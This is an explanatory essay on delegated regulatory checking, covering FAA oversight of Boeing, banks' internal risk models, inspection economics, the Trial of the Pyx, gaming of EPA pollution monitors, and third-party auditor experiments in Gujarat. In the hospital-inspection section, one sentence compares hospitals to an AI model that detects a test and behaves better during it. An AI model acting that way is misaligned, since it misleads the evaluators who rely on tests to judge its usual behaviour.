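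The 2015 audit had already found that the FAA was directing its oversight badly. The agency's staffing model used the average time spent on oversight, whatever the size of the company, and left out the Boeing office, which then had about 40 staff. At five companies, roughly half of the 123 findings from two years of team audits were minor, such as a company using its marketing name on a technical document. In another case, the FAA and a company took more than a year to deal with informal notes left in a project folder.

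The teams did not examine large parts of the work. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 unit staff in manufacturing and reviewed nine of them in a year, partly because of limited resources and travel. The inspector general's statistician thought the sample should have been almost 60. Another 411 unit staff worked at suppliers, including 101 abroad. The FAA reviewed 16 of the 411, all in the United States and all from one company. On the six teams the auditors examined, 44 per cent of inspectors and engineers did not complete the minimum number of inspections, although the teams and FAA headquarters disagreed about what the minimum was.

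The companies' own audits could have helped. Four of them recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, but the FAA's offices had no consistent way to follow up on such reports. The Department of Transportation OIG recommended that the FAA direct its oversight to the areas of highest risk. The FAA agreed and promised to have new criteria and tools by March 2017. In 2021 the OIG found that the FAA still had no risk-based approach.

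### Pressure on the people who sign

At Boeing, the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to the 2021 audit quoted by World of Aviation. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at GE Aviation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he was responsible both for testing engines on the FAA's behalf and for preparing them to pass.

Boeing had received a warning before it finished the MAX. FAA investigations had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two people leading Boeing's unit from advocating for Boeing. The company paid $12 million to settle this and other violations and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profit reached nearly $20 billion in 2018, so even the full $36 million would have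 been a small expense.

A Boeing survey in November 2016 found that 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the FAA had experienced "undue pressure", according to the House Transportation Committee. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that a 2016 internal review found that about a third of these employees were concerned about interference. Boeing collected these answers itself, so it had evidence of the problem while the FAA was still certifying the MAX.

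Between May and July 2021, the FAA itself interviewed 32 of the unit's roughly 1,400 staff, and 11 raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, gives the result as 35 per cent, but even if the FAA had chosen the 32 at random, the true share could have been anywhere between about a fifth and a half. The employees' comments are perhaps more informative. According to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*, some said that the pressure wasn't always overt and could come from fellow engineers trying to stay on schedule. One said they felt the pressure but stood up to it.

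This kind of pressure is hard to prohibit, because a manager who asks when a report will be ready may be interfering or just scheduling work. The 2021 audit found documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed for a finding without leaving enough time for a review. In early 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for violations that included undue pressure on unit members. *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, published by Fierce Electronics, describes one case that also included an allegation that Boeing had set up the unit improperly.

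### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each unit member itself and to assign safety advisers who can speak to members directly. The Senate Commerce Committee pointed out that an earlier system, in which the FAA designated individual engineers, had included both safeguards.

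Another provision addresses the error behind MCAS by barring the FAA from delegating work on a safety-critical design feature until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to it. The Act also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, and allowed larger penalties for undue pressure. It required manufacturers to adopt a formal system for managing safety risks, and ordered the FAA to find out whether it had enough engineers.

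The FAA was slow to carry out several of these duties. It missed the September 2021 deadline for its staffing review, and it did not propose the rule on safety management until January 2023, although Congress had told it to begin work within 30 days. It has done better on the 2021 audit. By June 2026 the Department of Transportation OIG listed only two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open. One of them concerns the rule on how to certify new technology in an old aircraft model, an issue central to the MAX.

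The expert panel required by the Act spent a year examining Boeing, conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for interference with unit members. Boeing had several programmes to protect its unit but gave the panel no figures on whether they worked. The panel relied mainly on interviews, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees beforehand, so the panel's findings can show that problems persisted but not how common they were. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024.

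A Boeing survey from May 2024 suggests that the wider pressure persisted. Only 47 per cent of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their teams maintained standards under schedule pressure, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Under the international rules known as Basel II, regulators let large banks estimate the risk with their own models. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes a bargain in which banks would develop the models and supervisors would spot-check them but otherwise leave the banks alone.

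In the advanced version, the bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default, the share of the loan it would then lose, and how much the borrower would owe at the time. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. Suppose a bank lends €1 million, estimates a 1 per cent probability of default and expects to lose 40 per cent of the money if the borrower defaults. Its expected loss is €4,000. If the true probability is 2 per cent, the expected loss is €8,000. The formula for capital is more complicated, but a lower estimated probability of default generally reduces the requirement and lets the bank lend more with the same capital.

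In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) tested whether banks made use of this. Germany introduced the model-based approach in stages, so for a time some loans came under the banks' own models while others stayed under the older rules. With data on individual loans, the economists could compare each group's predicted risk, capital requirements and later defaults.

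The banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. For borrowers with a predicted default rate of 1 per cent, an error of that size would put the true rate at 1.5 to 2 per cent. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet Behn and colleagues found that the rules treated them as significantly less risky. Large banks' capital requirements fell, and these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted models.

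An honest mistake could explain some of this, since a model built on data from good years will underestimate defaults in bad ones. But the banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new approach, which suggests that someone in the bank knew they were riskier. Like Braithwaite's drug companies, which kept two kinds of record, these banks seem to have told outsiders less than they knew. The study can't show whether modellers skewed their estimates or managers picked models with convenient results.

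Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler, more transparent rules would work better. PGGM (2024), a Dutch investor that takes on some of the credit risk of banks' loans, argues that internal models give banks and investors the fullest understanding of that risk. Both could be right, since a model may be very useful for deciding whom to lend to and still be a poor basis for a capital requirement, because only the second use rewards the bank for a low estimate.

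Borrowers default often enough that a bank's supervisor can compare the bank's estimates with what happened and correct a model that is consistently too optimistic. Crashes, like chemical accidents, are too rare for the FAA to check findings this way, so it has to pay more attention to the people who make them.

### Who hires the checkers and sets their pay

FAA approval can keep an unqualified or compromised person out of a unit, but it gives the agency much less influence over how members are treated once they join. Braithwaite's worry about punishments short of dismissal applied at Boeing too. The FAA's expert panel found that the company could still affect members' salaries and their ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs). Some members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it.

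In 2021 Boeing separated the management of its unit from the design engineers and business divisions. Three years later, some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and the written procedures still described the old structure. The supervisors who controlled these engineers' pay and careers also took part in Boeing's annual audits of how well they did their work for the FAA. A regulator that wants independent staff should therefore check who decides their pay, even if the organization chart shows them as separate.

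Separation also has drawbacks. Unit members and other engineers told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, because an argument might look like interference. Members outside the main sites near Seattle felt isolated, and experienced people were leaving faster than Boeing replaced them. A unit cut off from the designers will find it harder to understand a new system, which was the FAA's difficulty with MCAS. It seems better to let checkers work closely with designers but take decisions about the checkers' pay and promotion away from the managers whose projects they check.

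Managers' pay also matters because it affects how much they mind a delay. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4 per cent of Boeing's annual incentive award for executives in 2022.

### A line to the regulator

Some Boeing staff who acted for the FAA on the MAX raised safety issues within the company, but the House Transportation Committee found several cases in which they did not pass important information to the agency, because nothing required them to. Braithwaite's scheme would have required their unit to report any issue on which management had overruled it. The unit was good enough at finding problems for its reports to have helped.

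The Act's safety advisers give unit members someone to call. But the FAA's expert panel heard that FAA staff had asked members for information outside their delegated work, such as on Boeing's control of its suppliers. The panel recommended that the agency stop. Colleagues who see unit members as government informants will tell them less, which is a reason to keep any duty to report as narrow as Braithwaite's.

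The regulator's access to information also depends on what it does with that information. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. FAA staff told the 2024 panel that their managers and Boeing had made agreements that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either group. A unit member who has taken a risk by refusing Boeing is unlikely to do it again after the FAA gives in to the company.

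### Protection from retaliation

Since the crashes, Boeing has set up an internal reporting channel called Speak Up and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. The FAA's expert panel reported that many employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their manager. That can work well if the manager is sympathetic, but Boeing did not consistently record such reports. Under its procedures, managers could also investigate complaints from their own part of the company.

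Legal protection is most useful against dismissal, which leaves evidence. It is much harder to prove that a manager passed someone over for promotion because of a finding made two years earlier. A regulator could compare the pay, promotions and furloughs of unit members who had refused approvals with those of similar colleagues. No single decision would prove retaliation, but a pattern across several hundred people would be difficult to explain any other way.

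### Authority to stop work

A unit member stops work by withholding a signature. This power can be strong, particularly for members who issue airworthiness certificates, the last step before an aircraft may fly. In 2015 the Department of Transportation OIG visited four companies that certified aircraft or engines and found that the FAA didn't keep the data it needed to direct its oversight to these members.

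The power to refuse covers only the questions a unit member has to answer. Nobody had to decide whether to approve MCAS as a significant new system, because Boeing had not presented it as one. A refusal can also put the blame for a delay on one named person, which makes schedule pressure harder to resist. Companies could reduce that pressure by requiring a second unit member to agree before anyone reverses a refusal, and by notifying the FAA at the same time. The FAA can also intervene, as it did when it took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft. It later returned part of that authority.

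Modellers at banks have no comparable power to hold up a loan by refusing to sign. The bank can overrule a modeller who objects to a low estimate and go on lending, with no visible sign of the objection. The supervisor could instead set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model produces. This would limit how much a bank could gain from a low estimate, though it would not make the estimates honest.

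## How often to inspect, and what to look at

A regulator that leaves the checking to a company still has to decide how often to inspect it. This depends mainly on how much the company would save by breaking the rules.

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a company *c* a year, and that the regulator inspects it in any given year with probability *p*. If the company has broken the rule, an inspection finds the fault with probability *d*, and the company then pays a penalty *F*. Breaking the rule costs the company *p* × *d* × *F* a year on average, so a company that cares only about money will comply if

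*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *c*

If complying costs $2 million a year, the penalty is $50 million and an inspection finds the fault 40 per cent of the time, each inspection costs a violator $20 million on average. The yearly chance of an inspection then has to be at least 10 per cent for the expected penalty to match the cost of complying. Inspectors who found the fault 80 per cent of the time could come half as often, so a regulator can sometimes train its inspectors better instead of hiring more. Honest records kept by a company's internal control unit also make inspections more effective if they lead an inspector to the fault.

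In theory, a regulator could save even more by raising the penalty. With a fine of $500 million, a 1 per cent chance of inspection would be enough. But a company can't pay more than it owns and, as Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out, officials can hardly ever use a penalty that would close it. If officials punish only half of the faults they find, they have to inspect twice as often.

### Why visits should be unpredictable

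Suppose a regulator oversees 100 similar factories and can visit ten a year. If it visits them in a fixed order, a factory that has just been inspected knows that no inspector will come for nine years, and it can save $2 million a year by not complying. If the regulator instead draws ten names at random each year and keeps them secret, every factory always faces a 10 per cent chance of inspection, which is just enough to deter it. The draw has to include the factories visited last year, because otherwise they would know that no inspector was coming this year.

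The date within the year should be a surprise too, at least for faults that a company can quickly hide or correct. A factory, for example, can switch on a filter for one day at little cost. Surprise matters less for faults that take longer to fix, such as Boeing's flight-control software, which the company could not have redesigned just before an announced inspection.

The formula leaves out several things. Managers don't know *p* and have to guess it from what has happened to them and their competitors. A manager who cuts a corner may have changed jobs by the time an inspector arrives. An accident or an unhappy employee may expose the fault without any inspection, which makes cheating riskier than the formula implies. On the other hand, a company that hides faults well can lower *d*. Inspectors also tell companies about hazards they didn't know about and would gladly fix.

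Some companies obey a rule because they think it is right. *From chasing violations to managing risks* (Blanc, 2016), a thesis on regulatory inspections, cites the legal philosopher John Finnis for the idea that a law obliges people most fully when it matches a basic moral norm. If so, regulators may need to watch companies less for poisoning a river than for breaking a rule about paperwork.

### The Trial of the Pyx

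The king, barons and merchants brought metal to the London Mint to be made into coins, and they wanted to be sure that the master of the mint wasn't keeping some for himself. Their solution was the Trial of the Pyx, which Stigler (1996) traces back to about 1150 in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*. At regular intervals the mint put some of its new coins into a box called the pyx. At the trial, a jury counted and weighed these coins, tested their purity, and compared the results with the legal standard. According to HistData's dataset notes, *Trial of the Pyx*, the mint's coins were tested this way for about eight centuries, and the 1848 trial covered 10,000 of them.

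The officials had to use samples, because there were too many coins to weigh one by one and an assay destroys the coin. Under instructions from 1280, the master and another official, the changer, were to mix the coins thoroughly on a table. The changer was then to take handfuls from the middle of the heap, moving round it nine or ten times, until he had six pounds. The officials weighed coins in batches of perhaps a hundred, which meant one weighing error per batch instead of a hundred.

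No mint could make every coin exactly right, so the master's contract allowed for some error, called the remedy. A master who made coins too light was cheating his customers, and if he made them too heavy, people would pick out the heaviest and melt them down for a profit. According to some early documents, a master who went outside the remedy could lose life or limb.

Officials miscalculated the remedy for a batch by multiplying the allowance for one coin by the number of coins. Random errors partly cancel, because some coins are heavy and others light, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of coins. The medieval mint didn't have this rule, which Abraham de Moivre worked out for a simple case in the 1730s.

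Suppose each coin should weigh 10 grams and individual coins typically vary by 2 per cent, or 0.2 grams. The total weight of 10,000 coins will typically vary by 0.2 grams times the square root of 10,000, which is 20 grams. That is 0.02 per cent of the 100 kilograms they should weigh. If the remedy is 1 per cent, the batch can be a kilogram light and still pass.

A master who makes every coin 0.9 per cent too light keeps 900 grams of metal from each batch of 10,000 coins, including this one. He fails only if this batch happens to be another 100 grams lighter by chance. That is five times the typical variation, and the odds against it are more than three million to one. A remedy of 60 grams would have caught him almost every time and would hardly ever have condemned an honest master.

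The real margin was probably smaller, because an honest master needed more than 60 grams of allowance. If the mint's scales were slightly off, the errors in its coins would all run in the same direction instead of cancelling. Stigler finds only limited evidence that masters exploited the flaw. The English testified that the French did, and he suspects the French thought the same of the English.

For a master who stole this carefully, *d* was close to zero. Neither more frequent trials nor a worse punishment would have deterred him.

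### Cleaner air every sixth day

American law sets limits on fine particles in outdoor air. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter rules and its government can lose federal money for roads. For many years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let a large share of its monitoring sites measure particles only once every six days. It used a fixed cycle because a random one would have cost more to administer, and it published the dates online a year ahead.

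Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to compare particle pollution on monitored days and the other five days at 1,193 of these sites, in 563 counties, from 2001 to 2013. The satellite estimates the particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. The air above the sites contained 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on days when the monitors were running than on other days. Pollution did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days.

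Probably little else in nature or industry repeats every six days, and Zou's other comparisons also suggest that the monitoring schedule causes the gap. He found no gap at sites that measured every day, or across a group of more than 800 monitors that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When the agency retired a six-day monitor, the gap at that site disappeared, mostly because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have run.

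The gap averaged only 1.6 per cent, but it was above 7 per cent when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Someone was apparently cutting pollution when a bad reading could bring penalties. Zou doubts that factories could have coordinated this on their own. He suspects local governments, which follow the readings and would face those penalties. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to drive less and save energy, on a day when the monitors were running.

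The satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and it measures the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe. These limits make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they can't easily explain why the gap follows the EPA's calendar.

The agency could close most of this gap fairly cheaply. At sites that measured every third day, the difference was less than 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, although Zou detected a response at those far from any daily monitor. Measuring every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day cycle to daily measurement would have added about $12 million to a national monitoring budget of $48 million. Keeping the dates secret might have been cheaper still, though the local agencies that run the monitors would have had to know them.

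### Hospitals during an inspection

Even when a visit is unannounced, staff know they are being inspected once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, arrives unannounced every 18 to 36 months and watches how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, taken from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

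Of the 244,787 patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Barnett and his colleagues estimated a reduction of 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That would mean about 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted in inspection weeks, though the true number could be as low as 25 or as high as 540. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real dates gave a larger fall in deaths than 99.5 per cent of the shuffled ones.

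The effect was largest in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left. Nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. Infections, which better handwashing should reduce, did not change, and neither did most of the other safety measures the researchers examined. The researchers suggest that doctors and nurses pay more attention when someone is watching.

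The visits seem to have saved lives, but the inspectors saw each hospital in an unusually good week and so got a misleading picture of its usual care. An AI model that detects a test and behaves better during it would mislead its evaluators in the same way.

### Random visits and chosen visits

In California the benefits of a visit lasted much longer. From 1996 to 2006 the state's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 uninspected employers, each from the same industry and part of the state as its pair. Relative to the uninspected firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The confidence intervals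 are wide, from about 2 to 18 per cent for injuries and 8 to 51 per cent for costs.

The improvement lasted for at least five years, and the economists found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business. Perhaps the result differs from the hospitals' because a guard on a machine stays there after the inspector leaves, while extra attention does not last.

Levine told Congress that the team had used insurance claims instead of the injury logs that companies must keep because inspectors often tell companies to improve their logs. Recorded injuries can therefore rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled after the federal government fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records.

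The inspected employers were chosen at random, but the researchers couldn't tell which others had been in the draw and not picked, so they had to use similar employers as the comparison group. For this reason, the Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" in its review of the study. The study also measures the effect of an inspection, not of the threat of one, which both groups faced. It therefore supports inspections but doesn't test the formula, which concerns only the threat.

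An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of more frequent inspections. The state's pollution regulator had too few inspectors and normally chose which plants to visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, describes the design. Researchers randomly selected 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra inspections. Each was to have at least one visit at the start of the year and a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits in all. Officials could not choose which plants got the extra visits.

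This roughly doubled the number of inspections, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance improved only slightly. The plants were about twice as likely to be cited for a violation, but no more likely to be penalized. The regulator reserved penalties for extreme polluters, so the expected penalty for an ordinary violator stayed small even with twice as many inspections.

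The extra visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the officials' own choices did. Left to themselves, officials visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues built a model of these choices and estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That ratio comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results. (The researchers also ran a separate experiment in Gujarat on how to pay private auditors.)

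This is consistent with the argument for random visits, which assumed that the factories were alike. Suppose that 20 of the 100 factories would save $8 million a year by cheating and the other 80 would save $2 million. If each inspection still costs a violator $20 million on average, deterring the 20 takes a 40 per cent chance of a visit each year, and deterring the 80 takes 10 per cent. That is eight visits to each group, or 16 a year. If the regulator inspected all the factories at the same rate, it would need 40 visits to deter everyone. If it could make only eight visits, spreading them evenly would deter nobody, but making them all to the 20 would deter that whole group. It should therefore set different rates for different groups and choose factories at random within each group. It can also raise the rate for companies it has caught before.

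To do this, a regulator has to know which companies belong in which group. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied a programme in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting wherever the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

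The accuracy of those predictions depends on the data, much of which comes from the companies. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, choosing workplaces by their injury rates alone sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules but report a lot of injuries. It also misses firms that under-report, and firms with serious hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone badly. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution, though its officials chose which plants to inspect better than chance.

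A regulator has good reason to keep some visits random even when targeting works, because random visits let it estimate how much its targeted visits are missing. Suppose it visits 200 companies at random and finds serious faults at 20 of them. If its inspectors find only 40 per cent of faults, the true number of companies with serious faults is nearer 50. The regulator can measure its inspectors' detection rate by planting faults and counting how many they find, as Braithwaite's quality manager did with his laboratory staff.

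### Inspecting products and inspecting systems

The jury at the Trial of the Pyx tested the mint's coins, not its weighing methods or the training of its workers. The main advantage of examining products is that the inspector doesn't have to believe anything the company says. Weighing a coin shows whether it is light, even if the master has recorded it at full weight.

Product inspection works poorly when faults are rare. If one item in 1,000 is defective, an inspector who tests 300 has about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one bad item, and would need to test about 3,000 to raise that to 95 per cent. If the test destroys the item, as an assay does, large samples soon become expensive. Inspectors also learn little from testing a finished product about why it failed.

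An inspector can instead examine the company's system for checking its own work, including whether staff are qualified, whether they carry out the required tests, and whether anyone acts on the results. Most delegations rely on this kind of inspection because one visit can cover all the company's products, including future ones. But the inspector depends on the company's records, and a company can follow its procedures and still produce something dangerous, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

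Records can mislead even when every entry is true. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for local governments that switched off their air monitors when they expected bad air. They compared the times when monitors were off with the pollution alerts the same governments had issued from their own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found groups with suspicious gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. An inspector who read only the recorded measurements would have found nothing wrong. A regulator can make the same kind of comparison wherever a company keeps two sets of records for different purposes.

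The most direct way to test a checking system is to repeat some of its checks. The federal agency that runs Medicare does this with hospitals by having state inspectors re-examine a sample. According to *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, the Joint Commission had missed most of the hospitals where state inspectors found deficiencies. The commission objected that this was an incomplete test of its work, and GAO agreed that it had looked at only one aspect of that work. A hospital can also get worse between the two visits, so the agency had to judge whether each deficiency had been there at the first visit.

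Checks on fuel pumps are easy to repeat. If a company has passed 10,000 pumps and an official retests 300 of them at random and finds none faulty, the official can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the pumps are faulty. Almost 100 pumps could still be faulty, but motorists can probably tolerate that.

An aircraft manufacturer has only one design for each model, so the regulator can't sample designs in this way. It can repeat the company's analysis of a few features but, given what happened with MCAS, it should choose those features itself.

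## Who chooses, pays and checks the outside auditor

A regulator with too few inspectors can require companies to hire outside auditors. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a fault may lose the client, and one known to be lenient will easily find others. Britain had this problem soon after it appointed its first factory inspectors.

### Doctors who certified children's ages

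The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* kept children under nine out of most textile mills and limited the hours of those a little older, but a child's age was hard to prove. Kirby (2014), in *Certifying Surgeons, Children's Ages and Physical Growth*, points out that parish registers recorded baptisms, which could come long after the birth, and that a nine-year-old in England had no reliable birth record to show until 1846. Some of the new civil records were false, because registrars were paid for each entry and sometimes made entries up.

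The Act therefore required a local surgeon or physician to examine the child and certify that it had the ordinary strength and appearance of a child of nine. An inspector or magistrate had to countersign the certificate within three months. *A History of Factory Legislation*, by Hutchins and Harrison, reports that dentists and cow-doctors issued certificates. Many properly qualified surgeons depended on the goodwill of mill owners and workers for their practice, and even some with good reputations adopted whatever standard the manufacturers wanted.

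Parents often wanted their children's wages as much as mill owners wanted the labour. In a factory inspector's account on The Peel Web, a history site, a girl had a certificate giving her age as thirteen, but her father, who employed her himself, admitted that she was eleven or twelve.

Rickards, the first inspector for the Manchester district, decided to appoint certain surgeons himself and accept certificates only from them. The Home Secretary objected but eventually gave way, and the other inspectors copied the idea. Appointing the surgeons didn't stop a simpler fraud, in which a family or mill sent an older child to the doctor and a younger one to work with the certificate. One certificate could serve for a hundred children. A boy in Glasgow went from doctor to doctor and sold his certificates for a shilling or two. Rickards then advised his surgeons to keep a duplicate of each certificate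 and visit the mills to compare the duplicates with the children.

The test of age was also weak, since a large eight-year-old can look like a small ten-year-old. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a minister told the Commons in March 1837 that the government's lawyers thought inspectors should not judge age by strength and appearance alone if there was other evidence.

The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* let inspectors appoint and dismiss certifying surgeons, subject to an appeal to the Secretary of State. Nobody who ran a factory or had a financial interest in one could hold the post. Other qualified doctors could issue certificates, but a magistrate had to countersign them with the child present. The magistrate could not be a factory owner or an owner's father, son or brother. An inspector could take the surgeon into a mill to check.

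So the inspectors had changed who chose the certifier and added a second check of the children. Their reports are good evidence of how people cheated, but they don't include a count of false certificates before and after the changes, so it's hard to say how much each one helped.

### When to send a second auditor

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) analyses a similar problem inside a company. The manager knows things the shareholders don't, and the shareholders can use an auditor's report to decide how to reward or punish the manager. An internal auditor costs nothing extra but may take a bribe to keep quiet. An external auditor is expensive but is assumed to be honest.

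A simplified version shows how the two can work together. Suppose the internal auditor has found a fault that would cost the manager *F* if it came out. The manager would pay up to *F* for silence. If the internal auditor reports that all is well, the shareholders send the external auditor with probability *q*, and the external auditor finds the fault with probability *r*. The manager then loses *F* after all, and the internal auditor loses *L* for having hidden it. Silence saves the pair *F* but costs them *q* × *r* × (*F* + *L*) on average, so they gain nothing from colluding if

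*q* × *r* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose the manager would lose $1 million and the internal auditor $4 million. The right-hand side is then one fifth. If the external auditor finds 80 per cent of hidden faults, the shareholders need to send an external auditor after 25 per cent of the favourable reports. At $200,000 per external audit, that costs an average of $50,000 per favourable report.

The visits have to be random for the same reason a regulator's inspections do. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* finds that the best contract may include random external audits.

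A manager who faces harsher punishment has more to hide and so can offer a larger bribe. If the manager stands to lose $2 million instead of $1 million, the right-hand side rises to one third and the shareholders have to send the external auditor about 42 per cent of the time. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that the maximum punishment isn't the best one, even when auditing is free. But auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose, so the punishment can't be small either.

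Auditors also need good information. If the external auditor in this example found only 15 per cent of hidden faults, even an audit after every favourable report would not deter collusion.

The model assumes the shareholders carry out the audits they announced. But once they believe everyone is behaving, they have little reason to pay for another audit. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) drop this assumption and find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even if the sanctions for fraud are very stiff.

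A more basic problem is that external auditors are not always honest. An auditor paid by the company may act much like the internal auditor in the model.

### What happened when Gujarat assigned the auditors

The best evidence on this comes from another experiment in Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors got their work and pay (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

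This scheme already had many of the safeguards reformers usually ask for. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. Yet plants, auditors and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The regulator barely read them, and the industry had gone to court to abolish the scheme, complaining that officials didn't follow up on the reports.

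Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

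- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

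Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants still under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect this. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants were over the legal limit for particulate matter, a type of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were.

The auditors seem to have preferred numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They reported 73 per cent of particulate readings in a narrow band just below the limit, but the re-checks found only 19 per cent there. The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so this suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe figure without measuring.

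| | Plant chooses and pays | Assigned auditor, central pay and re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the plants with assigned auditors, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

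Advance notice is a more innocent explanation for part of the original gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the re-checks were a surprise. But advance notice can't explain why the two groups' reports differed so much, because plants under the new rules also had appointments with their auditors.

### Whether the plants got cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Several extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the overall difference. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings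 reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

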